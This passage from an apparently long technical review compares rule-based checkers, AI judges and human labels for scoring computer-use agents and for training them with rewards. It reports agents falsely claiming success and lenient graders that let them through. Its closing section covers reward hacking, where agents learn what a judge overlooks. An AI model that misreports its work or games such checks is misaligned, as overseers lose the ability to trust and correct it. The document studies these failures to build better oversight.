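| Orders the right cereal and joins a paid delivery service | Fail | Pass |

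The last run passes because the checker reads only the list of orders. The checker's author could have it compare the whole database before and after the run, which would reveal the subscription. But that comparison would also pick up harmless changes, such as an updated list of recently viewed products, and the author would have to decide which changes to ignore.

Zhang and colleagues found many such gaps in official checkers:

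| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 146 | 57 |
| DeepSWE, programming | 106 | 36 |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional work | 82 | 27 |

On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the checker accepted at least one near-miss. On another 24, the correct response was to leave the database unchanged, for example because the airline's policy did not allow the customer's request. An agent that did nothing passed the database check on these tasks, and 23 of them had no other check.

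One task in Agents' Last Exam required assigning transactions to customers. The checker compared five totals but not the individual assignments, so a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. An AI auditor searched the benchmark's checkers for faults, and a second AI agent tried to refute its findings. Of the 158 suspected faults that remained, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict.

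This seems to contradict the web studies, where checkers were mostly too strict. Part of the difference comes from which runs the researchers examined. The audits by Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues covered only runs the checkers had marked as failed, so they could not have found lenient verdicts, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to build bad runs that might pass. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are counts of tasks with a fault, and do not show how often real agents benefit from one. The experts who labelled AgentRewardBench reviewed both passes and failures. On WebArena, they disagreed with 55 "fail" verdicts and 17 "pass" verdicts, so both kinds of error occurred in ordinary runs.

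### Generating checkers automatically

Veritas is also the name of Zhang and colleagues' system for writing checkers with an AI coding agent. The agent sees the task and its starting state, but no reference solution and no runs. Veritas gives it three kinds of help:

- a list of the evidence that the checker will be able to read
- a library of rules from fields such as banking and law
- nine principles for writing checkers, such as rejecting a run that only claims success

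The researchers compared the resulting verdicts with those of official checkers, after removing the official verdicts they had found faulty. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixes. It was lower on two benchmarks of command-line work, at 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on TB-Science.

Generated checkers were usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers rejected 97% of the runs that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The coding agent that wrote them had never seen a correct solution, so it could easily demand details that the task did not require. When the researchers removed the nine principles, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the coding agent added more requirements and its checkers rejected more correct runs.

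The rule library helped when the instruction left something out. In one airline task, the customer wanted to use all of her free baggage allowance. A checker written without Veritas's help treated a basic-economy ticket as including no free bags, so it rejected a correct booking that had one. With the library, the coding agent found a rule linking the allowance to membership, and its checker accepted the booking.

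Generated checkers could make it practical to cover many more tasks, but someone still has to test whether they work. Zhang and colleagues judged by hand whether each unexpected verdict on their test runs came from a fault in the checker or in the run. Most of those runs were artificial, and none of the four benchmarks requires an agent to click through a graphical interface, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well Veritas would write checkers for computer use.

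### Work without a fixed right answer

Even better checkers cannot fully judge open-ended work. If a user asks an agent to make slides look more professional, a program can confirm that the file opens, no slide is missing and the text stays inside its boxes. The agent could meet all these conditions and still make the slides uglier. Adding rules about fonts and colours would help only if good design always followed those rules.

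Developers can still use a checker for the parts of such a task that have definite answers. In a quarterly business review, for example, it could verify the spreadsheet totals and check that the presentation uses the same figures. A human reviewer could then focus on whether the slides are clear and persuasive.

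## Model-based reward compared with human judgement

An AI model can assess qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether slides look professional. It can also judge a run on a live shopping site, where the developer has no access to the database, and it does not need a new program for each task. But its judgements are predictions that may be wrong, so developers need human labels to find out how far to trust them.

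### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is a function V(g, T) of the user's instruction g and the trajectory T. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which returns a process score, an outcome label, and a diagnosis that lists each failure and the step where it happened.

Most judges are general-purpose models with a long prompt. The developer has to choose which parts of the run to put in it, and designs differ widely:

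| Judge | Screenshots | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 of a long run | None, only the agent's final answer |
| WebJudge | Those it rates most relevant to the task | All |
| Lù and colleagues' judge | The last one, or a text outline of the last page | All, with the agent's reasoning |
| Universal Verifier | Those it rates most relevant to each criterion | All |

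With any of these choices, the judge can miss a mistake such as the unwanted warranty described earlier. The last 30 screenshots may not show it, and a judge that receives hundreds may overlook it. Selecting the relevant screenshots makes evidence easier to find, but a filter for screens relevant to "buy the laptop" could discard the one with the warranty.

### The 2025 baseline

When Lù and colleagues compared 12 judges with the expert labels in AgentRewardBench, none reached 70% precision overall, not even the GPT-4o judge mentioned earlier. The least precise, at 52.5%, worked from text summaries of how each page had changed. The judges were more precise on WorkArena's simple office tasks (77% to 100%) than on the longer ones in WorkArena++ (43% to 67%).

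The judges were mostly too lenient, and more so for some agents than others. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge estimated success rates of 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 50.0% for the GPT-4o agent, while the experts put them at 33.3% and 42.3%. The judge therefore ranked the two agents in the wrong order, as the benchmark's checkers had.

Many of the judge's mistakes started with the agent's own text. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. In the cereal run, however, the agent told the user only that it had found the box, and the judge introduced the claim that it had bought it.

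Giving a judge more evidence did not always help. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with a text outline of the page, and 62.1% with both.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, published in 2026, splits the judgement into many small requests to a model:

1. A model writes the criteria from the instruction alone.
2. It gives provisional scores using only the text of the agent's actions.
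3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, from 0 to 10.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps a few of the highest-rated screenshots. If two have the same rating, it prefers the later one.
5. The model examines the selected screenshots and notes what each shows about its criterion.
6. It decides which conditional criteria apply and checks whether the rubric assumed something false, such as that a product was in stock.
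7. It scores the criteria again with the visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
8. It searches the run for side effects and calculates the process score.
9. It gives a separate verdict on the outcome.
10. It lists the failures and where they occurred.

The ratings in step 3 form a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. With invented ratings, part of the table for the cereal run might look like this:

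| Screenshot | Identify the cheapest cereal | Put it in the cart | Place the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Product page | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cart with a "Place order" button | 1 | 10 | 6 |

For the last criterion, the most relevant screenshot shows the cart, with the order not yet placed. The model therefore has to answer a narrow question about one screenshot, and the agent's success at finding the cereal is less likely to influence its answer.

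The two rounds of scoring, before and after the model sees the screenshots, are meant to catch invented facts. If a model has the screenshots from the start, it may use them to fill in support for claims the agent made without any basis. Comparing the two scores exposes these claims. In one run, the agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the right research paper, which gave an improvement of 2.8%, but told the user 6.2%. Rosset and colleagues think that even people would probably miss this error.

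The judge also has rules for missing evidence. An agent fails if it states a price that appears on no screen, or names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. But it may reasonably report that a business has no online booking if it looked through the site and found no sign of it.

Scoring a run this way with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model requests: three to write and check the rubric and give provisional scores, 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to examine the selected ones, and five for the remaining steps. The requests that rate screenshots can go to a cheaper model and run in parallel.

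### Accuracy compared with older judges

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge on two sets of human outcome labels. In-house experts labelled one set of 140 runs, and the Browserbase annotators labelled a second set of 106. Each cell in the table lists the in-house figure first, then the Browserbase figure. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge marked as failures.

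| Judge and model | Kappa with people | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

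The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. A developer who is collecting training examples can make up for the rejected runs by generating more. The rejections matter more when the verifier is used to measure an agent, because they make the agent's success rate look too low.

A judge with a low false positive rate can still have low precision when the agent usually fails, because false positives then make up a larger share of the runs it passes. The published rates imply that about 81 of the 140 in-house runs succeeded, so nearly every run the judge passed there was good. In the Browserbase set, only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded. The judge passed 8% of the failures, which is about seven bad runs, along with about 12 good ones, so its precision was little more than 60%.

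Neither kappa is an independent test of the judge, because Rosset and colleagues developed it on the in-house set and the Browserbase annotators had already seen its verdict. When annotators had not seen the verdict, kappa was only 0.39.

Moving the older judges to GPT-5.2 mainly made them stricter. On the in-house set, WebVoyager's judge passed far fewer failures but rejected many more successes, so its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. WebJudge's accuracy fell from 72% to 64%. A better model cannot use evidence that the judge's design leaves out or buries among dozens of other images. The upgrade helped WebVoyager's judge considerably on the Browserbase set, so the claim that a stronger model adds little holds better for the in-house set.

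The fairest test of the Universal Verifier's design is to compare it with other judges that use the same model. On the in-house set, it reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge, and 0.59 with o4-mini, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. The design therefore makes a difference. But with GPT-4o the Universal Verifier also passed 36% of failed runs, so its near-zero false positive rate depends on the model too. The paper's headline comparison, between that near-zero rate and WebVoyager's 45%, combines the two effects, and the change of model accounts for most of the drop.

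The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark's results. Under the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge, a GPT-5 agent had a success rate of 90.6% and the small Fara-7B model had 74.6%. Under the Universal Verifier, the rates were 71.0% and 37.9%, about twice as far apart. The true rates may lie in between, since the Universal Verifier rejects many good runs.

### How human labels shaped the judge

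Researchers used human labels to guide the writing of the Universal Verifier's code (about 3,000 lines) and prompts (about 2,000 lines). One researcher changed the design, ran the verifier on the 140 in-house runs, compared its verdicts with the experts' and studied the disagreements. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, agreement (kappa) rose from near zero to about 0.7. Better rubrics alone produced about half the gain.

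The most useful changes came from seeing what several of the judge's mistakes had in common. The judge had failed one run because the agent inferred, without proof, that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, and another because the agent did not distinguish an apartment from a rental unit. The researcher concluded that the judge should separate quibbles from critical failures, and agreement rose sharply.

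Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do this work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and general design principles, but replaced all the prompts with blanks. The agent could edit the prompts, run the judge and compare its output with the human labels. Any change that raised the false positive rate was automatically undone, and a second agent checked that the first had not copied test examples into the prompts.

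The agent reached a kappa of about 0.55 in about a day, 5% of the time the researcher took. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality, although dividing the agent's kappa by the expert's gives nearly 80%. The agent tended to adjust thresholds and wording to fix individual cases, and missed the structural changes that had helped the researcher most.

Starting from the researcher's best version, the agent found further improvements. One was to replace general advice to be reasonable with the question of whether a reasonable user would call the output useful. This corrected more than ten wrong rejections. Another was to show the model the rubric score before it decided the outcome.

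Some of these gains may be due to chance. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa seemed to fall, then accepted them after it measured the baseline again and found that the earlier baseline score had been unusually high. Both the researcher and the agent also consulted the same 140 labels repeatedly, so some edits may suit only the labelled runs. Testing the finished design on human labels that nobody had used during development would show how much of the improvement carries over to other runs.

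### Simple judges on phone runs

Results from phone agents cast doubt on the value of elaborate judge designs. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six kinds of judge with five models on their 931 human-labelled runs. Their own simple judge uses the instruction, the actions and up to 48 downsized screenshots spread across the run, and assesses the run in a single request. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was right 90.9% of the time, the best result in the study.

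In 25 comparisons with purpose-built judges, the simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. WebJudge was 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the simple judge and used about 20 times as much text and image data. When the researchers left out the two weakest designs, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of design explained 11%.

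This seems to contradict Rosset and colleagues, but the studies compared different things. The Universal Verifier was not among the six designs, and nobody has tested the simple judge on the runs from Fara-7B. Phone runs are also often short enough for 48 screenshots to cover every step, whereas the same judge would skip most screens on a desktop run of several hundred steps. Using more but smaller images would not solve this, because accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with 192 tiny screenshots. Selecting evidence probably matters more as runs get longer, though neither study tested this directly.

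Models also differ in the kind of mistakes they make as judges. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined runs that at least four of the five existing judge designs got wrong. In 30 of the 48 cases with GPT-5-mini, the judges rejected good work, often because they relied on the final screen and missed a success earlier in the run. In 71 of the 78 cases with Qwen2.5-VL, they accepted failed work, such as picking a car park that was not the nearest. The researchers found no sign that judges favour agents built on related models, and the Qwen judge was harsher on failures by the Qwen agents.

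### False claims of success

Newer models are more accurate judges but are still lenient. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 new runs from Windows, Ubuntu, Android and the web. Three annotators independently read each run in full, and two senior reviewers decided the cases where the annotators disagreed. The labelling took about 800 hours.

The researchers also selected 284 hard runs from this set, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Many are false successes, where the agent reports that it has finished but has not.

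| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Failed runs caught, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Cost of judging all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | About $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.3% | $45 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | Not listed |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 60.2% | $1.36 |

These rates imply a precision of about 70% for GPT-4o, almost the same as on AgentRewardBench, and about 86% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, but one in seven of the runs that the best judge passed had actually failed. The strongest judges in the test date from spring 2026, and later models may do better.

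On the hard runs, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that labelled every run a failure would have been just as accurate, although it would have found no successful runs. The average judge was right only 52% of the time.

Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two thirds of all errors. To find out why, Sun, Cheng and colleagues changed the judges' input. By default, a judge received the last five screenshots and the text of every action and thought. Replacing some of those screenshots with others changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Judges therefore relied much more on the text than on the screenshots, so a confident false claim in the text could mislead them.

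Some of this reliance is sensible, because the text records the agent's actions as well as its comments on them. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning but kept its actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. They did not test removing the closing claim alone, so the experiment does not show how many false successes it accounts for.

The judges were also poor at grading how well an agent had worked. Annotators had rated each successful run on how closely its actions served the user's intention, using only the top two levels of the scale. GPT-5.5, the best judge on this question, averaged 58.7% correct across the two levels, while a judge that always gave the top rating would average 50%. Most judges gave nearly every run the top rating.

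### Combining verdicts

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the *OSReward* study, the top judges agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71 and tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the best three scored about one percentage point higher than the best single judge.

At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs. This is weak evidence that the pool could yield a large gain, because a pool with one judge that passes every run and one that fails every run would score 100% by the same measure. The difficulty is knowing which judge to trust on a particular run.

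A stricter approach is to accept a verdict only when the judges are unanimous. *CUARewardBench* tested this on 272 desktop runs of fewer than 25 steps. Its best single judge, using the open model GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9%. An ensemble of GLM-4.5V with two different prompts and Qwen2.5-VL with one of those prompts raised precision to 89.8%. When all three judges agreed that a run had failed, they were right 93.3% of the time. But the published rates imply that the ensemble gave no verdict on about 94 runs, more than a third.

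Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing how many votes a run needs to be accepted. Using GPT-5-mini, Wang, Gu and colleagues combined the votes of their six designs. Requiring three votes gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

Agreement between judges can also supply labels for training a cheaper judge. Sun, Cheng and colleagues collected verdicts on many more runs, kept those on which strong judges nearly all agreed, and trained a small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on about 97,000 examples. Training raised the share of failed runs the model detected in the human-labelled set from 59.9% to 86.0%. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-5.5. The training labels still contain any mistakes on which the strong judges agreed, and only the separate human labels can reveal those mistakes.

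Unanimity among judges also can't make up for evidence missing from the recording. *CUARewardBench* includes a task to compress an image to under 600 KB. The agent succeeded, but no screenshot showed the file size, so any number of judges viewing the recording could only guess whether it had.

### Inspecting the machine after the run

A judge can look up the file size if it has access to the machine. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong that does this. Once the agent has stopped, the judge finds out which applications, folders and databases are available, lists the requirements, and chooses how to check each one. It might take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database, and it uses each result to help decide what to inspect next.

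The program distinguishes observations from claims. A file or a screenshot taken after an action can support a requirement, while the agent's statement that it saved the file is only a hint about where to look. When the judge has access to the machine, it can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but it needs two separate checks to reject one. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains. The judge may only read, and the program compares the inspected files from before and after the check to make sure the judge has not changed them.

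VeriCUA's judge inspects the environment before writing its requirements, which helps it learn where an unfamiliar application stores its notes. Rosset and colleagues, by contrast, hide the run while the rubric is written so that the rubric cannot adapt to what the agent did. To limit such adaptation in VeriCUA, every mandatory requirement must follow from the user's instruction, and the judge may use what it finds on the machine only to interpret that instruction.

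In the main tests, Sun, Yu and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that reads the recording in one request. Both used Gemini 3 Flash, as did the agents. The table counts abstentions as failures, except in the last column.

| Tasks | Recording judge: accuracy | Recording judge: false positive rate | VeriCUA: accuracy | VeriCUA: false positive rate | VeriCUA: accuracy when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
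| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 15.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 24.8% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA gave a verdict on 70% to 82% of the runs. Across the three sets, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. In one case, an agent's claim about a phone's media files did not match the phone's records.

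These tests compared VeriCUA with each benchmark's own checker, not with a person's judgement. Like VeriCUA, the checkers read files and settings, so the two could agree partly because they use the same evidence, including when both miss something. OSWorld's checkers in particular are known to contain errors.

VeriCUA was tested against human labels on the *OSReward* recordings, without access to the machine. It agreed with the labels 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the single-request judge. On the hard runs, the figures were 70.4% and 57.4%. Searching a recording carefully therefore helps even when the judge cannot collect new evidence. For the cereal run on a live website, VeriCUA would normally have only the recording, because the shop would not give it access to the order database.

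### What human-level agreement establishes

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but that level of agreement would not show that it could replace an annotator.

One problem with the conclusion is that the judge's score measures agreement with the annotators' combined label, while the human score measures agreement between two individuals. A combined label is usually more accurate than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. On the phone runs, for example, the best judge matched the final labels 90.9% of the time, and pairs of annotators matched each other 88.4% of the time. If each annotator makes mistakes independently at a rate e, two of them disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 11.6% then gives an e of about 6%, so each annotator would be right about 94% of the time, which is still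 better than the judge. A fairer test would leave one annotator out, form the label from the others, and compare both the judge and that annotator with it.

People and judges can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a shop displays a confirmation page and then declines the payment a minute later. Every annotator and every judge would pass the recording and agree perfectly. Developing a judge against human labels can add more shared mistakes, because an edit that makes the judge repeat an annotator's oversight counts as an improvement. Developers could test the judge without relying on anyone's reading of the recording by planting known failures.

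Missing rare harms barely lowers a judge's overall accuracy. If an agent makes an unwanted purchase in 10 of 1,000 runs, a judge that misses all ten loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Lù and colleagues asked their judges about side effects separately. In one set-up, the GPT-4o mini judge found 70.8% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.2% of the runs it flagged had them. These rates imply that it flagged about 700 of the 1,106 runs to find 51 of the 72 with side effects. Flagging runs at random would have given a precision of 6.5%. The same judge's F1 of 71.7 on success did not reflect this weakness.

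Agreement also depends on the runs being judged. WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs in its original evaluation, but on 72% and 64% in the two sets used to test the Universal Verifier. Among the hard runs in the *OSReward* study, those on Windows were the most difficult for judges and those on phones the easiest. All 246 runs behind the Universal Verifier's kappas came from Fara-7B, a small model. A stronger agent may fail in subtler ways, and it is unclear how well the judge or the annotators would notice.

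A developer can reduce this uncertainty by having people label a random sample of the agent's own runs that includes enough failures. If a judge passes none of n failed runs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The in-house set contained about 59 failures, so even a judge that made no mistakes on them could have a false positive rate of 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failed runs with no mistakes.

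## Training agents on human, rule-based and model-based signals

A judge that passes one failed run in twenty distorts a benchmark score only slightly, but it can do more harm in training, depending on how the developer uses its verdicts. In rejection fine-tuning, the developer uses them to choose which finished runs the next agent will imitate. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward, and the agent keeps trying new behaviour until it finds something the judge will pass, which may be a failure.

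### Selecting runs to imitate

Suppose an agent has 30 successful runs and many failed ones, and a developer wants to train only on the successes. The table applies the error rates that Lù and colleagues measured on web agents in 2025.

| Who selects | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share of the selection that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checkers | About 17 | About 3 | 16% |
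| A GPT-4o judge | About 25 | About 11 | 30% |

The checkers keep fewer successful runs than the judge, but a smaller share of the runs they keep are failures. Given twice as many runs, they would keep about 34 successes and 6 failures, which is more successes and fewer failures than in the judge's selection.

However, more runs would not remove a consistent bias. Some of WebArena's checkers reject correct answers written in full sentences, so an agent that imitates the runs they accept may learn to answer in fragments. The judge tends to accept confident false claims, and an agent may learn to make them by imitating the runs the judge selects.

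A successful run can also contain many mistakes. He and colleagues had an OpenAI agent attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o kept 13,338 of the roughly 21,000 runs. o4-mini then graded the 97,000 steps in those runs and passed only 46,000. The researchers trained one agent on all the steps and another on only those that passed. The second agent still saw the bad steps in each run's history, so it could learn to recover from them without learning to imitate them. It completed an average of 39.6% of tasks across ten websites, compared with 29.9% for the agent trained on all the steps.

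Failed runs can contain good steps. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system that collects them. The system restarts failed runs from the point where they went wrong, gives the agent advice and records its recovery. One AI judge checks whether each step fits a sensible plan, and another checks whether the agent carried it out correctly. The system keeps the steps that pass, whether or not the run succeeded, and has produced about 800,000 training examples.

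People could not have reviewed that many steps, so the researchers compared the judges with human annotators on a sample and found 88.7% to 90.6% agreement. *Weblica* (2026), which describes training environments for web agents, reports 88% agreement for the GPT-4o judge that selected its 51,700 runs for imitation. These rates are high, but they do not show how many of the judges' errors resulted in bad work entering the training data.

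### Learning from groups of runs

Imitation can only teach what some run in the selection already does. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself and learns from the rewards. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the results:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

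Rᵢ is the reward for run i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes the actions in run i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. The table shows four failed attempts at the cereal task, each with a pass-or-fail reward and an invented graded score.

| What the agent did | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Graded score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never found the cereals | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.07 |
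| Put a more expensive box in the cart | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| Found the right box but left it on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Put the right box in the cart but did not order | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.60 |

With pass-or-fail rewards, every run's reward equals the average, so the agent learns nothing. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. With graded scores, the agent learns to get as far as the cart. Once a later attempt places an order, that run will score highest, and runs that stop at the cart may score below the average.

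*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *UI-Mate* discard groups in which every run has the same reward. This concentrates training on tasks that the agent can sometimes do, but a task contributes nothing until the agent succeeds at it or the judge wrongly marks a run as successful.

If the judge passes the run that stopped at the cart and fails the other three, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the false success gets a large advantage of +1.73. A false negative in a group with only one real success leaves all four rewards at zero. False positives are therefore the greater danger while the agent still fails most of the time. Later, when most runs in a group succeed, a false negative can do similar harm by penalising a successful run.

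Graded scores can also magnify noise. If four runs score 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the last run an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Yet the 0.01 difference may mean nothing. *UI-Mate*'s training subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, partly to avoid this problem.

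GRPO also normally gives every step in a run the same advantage, so in the cereal run, choosing the right box would be penalised as much as stopping at the cart. Failed runs also tend to have more steps. Suppose a successful run has 10 steps and a failed one has 30. If the ordinary average reward of 0.5 is subtracted, the successful run's steps add up to +5 and the failed run's to −15. *UI-Mate* weights the average by the number of steps, which lowers it to 0.25 and changes the totals to +7.5 and −7.5.

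### How SeekJudge calculates a reward

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to supply graded rewards quickly and cheaply. One open model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles:

- **Condense** compares the screens before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- **Ground** works out which button or field the agent's click landed on.
- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline and decides whether it contains enough evidence. If not, it picks a screenshot and asks a question about it.
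- **Analyze** receives only that question and that screenshot, and returns the answer.

Seek and Analyze can repeat this exchange for up to eight rounds. For the cereal run, Seek's question might be whether the last screenshot shows an order number, and Analyze's answer would be that it shows a cart with a "Place order" button.

The researchers gave Analyze only one screenshot because extra screenshots can distract a judge. They tested this with a different judge on 123 runs in which a single screenshot settles whether the agent succeeded. The judge always received that screenshot, but its F1 fell from 68 to 61 as they added others from the same run. Adding the same number of meaningless images did not lower F1, so the content of the extra screenshots caused the drop.

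At the end, Seek scores the run from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions: whether the goal was impossible, how ambiguous it was, how well the agent explored, how much of its route was redundant, how strong the evidence is for success and for failure, and how much of the task is complete. A small statistical model combines these into a trajectory score S. For training, it leaves out the scores for impossibility and ambiguity, which are the same for every attempt at a task. Seek also assigns each step to one of nine classes, each with a fixed score sₖ between −0.15 and +0.15. For a run of N steps, the reward is

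R = S + (2 ÷ N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

In an invented ten-step version of the cereal run, the trajectory score S is 0.40. Recognising the right box from its picture might score 0.10, putting it in the cart 0.15, and declaring the unfinished task complete −0.15, while the other seven steps score zero. The reward is 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. If the agent had instead admitted that it had not placed the order, with nothing else changed, the reward would be 0.45. The step scores therefore change the reward only slightly here, so most of the incentive to finish the purchase has to come from S. Because the formula averages the step scores, a longer run does not earn extra reward just for having more steps.

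The criteria for these scores are based on about 20 trajectories that a person labelled with the seven dimensions and the step classes. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, revised the scoring prompt until its output matched those labels well. Larger models then used the prompts to judge runs on 10,905 tasks, and the small model learned to reproduce their judgements. This method needs very little human labour, but a mistaken idea of success in the 20 labelled trajectories could spread to thousands of training examples.

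### SeekJudge compared with checkers

Wan and colleagues then trained agents with SeekJudge's rewards and with OSWorld's own checkers, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used two models and three groups of OSWorld tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system settings. Each group had 12 to 24 training tasks and a similar number of test tasks. The table shows success on the test tasks, averaged over five points during training. The Impress figures for Qwen3-VL-8B are inferred from the published averages.

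| Model and tasks | Trained on checkers | Trained on SeekJudge |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Chrome | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Impress | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, operating system | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Chrome | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Impress | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, operating system | 26.7% | 24.2% |
| Average | 26.5% | 29.8% |

SeekJudge's average gain was 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.15. Wan and colleagues estimated the standard error by repeating three training runs, so it covers chance differences between runs but not the choice of tasks. The test has only 12 operating-system tasks, each worth more than 8 points, so a different set of tasks could give a noticeably different result.

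The agents trained on checkers did better on the training tasks, at about 51% compared with 44%. This is unsurprising, because the same checkers supplied their rewards and measured their success. But these agents did worse on new tasks, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training tasks or their checkers, as can easily happen with so few tasks.

Checkers also scored the test, which, if anything, should have favoured the agents trained on checkers. This makes SeekJudge's gain more impressive. However, OSWorld's checkers contain known errors, and the result does not show whether people would prefer the work of the agents trained on SeekJudge.

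The reason SeekJudge helped is less clear. In a further test on Impress with UI-TARS, its full reward gave 38.8% success, compared with 33.6% for a graded score without the step scores and 35.9% for a pass-or-fail verdict. Repeated runs typically varied by about 2 points, so the test does not show that graded scores are better than pass-or-fail verdicts. But SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict gave a higher success rate than the checkers' 30.4%, so at least part of the gain probably came from its judgements. Adding each step's score directly to that step's reward gave no consistent improvement.

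SeekJudge also relied partly on labels from OSWorld's checkers, because the researchers used about 1,000 runs with those labels to fit the statistical model that produces S before training. When they replaced it on Impress with a version fitted to three judge benchmarks, two of which have human labels, the agent still reached 36.5%. Agents trained on verdicts from CUAJudge and OS-Themis, two judges that had no such fitting, averaged 24.8% and 24.1% across the six settings, below the agents trained on checkers.

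### Reward hacking

During training, the share of runs that a judge passes can rise because the agent is improving or because it is learning what the judge overlooks. To tell these apart, Wan and colleagues also ran OSWorld's checkers on every training run by Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate rose over 75 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Rise according to that source | Rise according to the checkers | Rise the checkers did not confirm |
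|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

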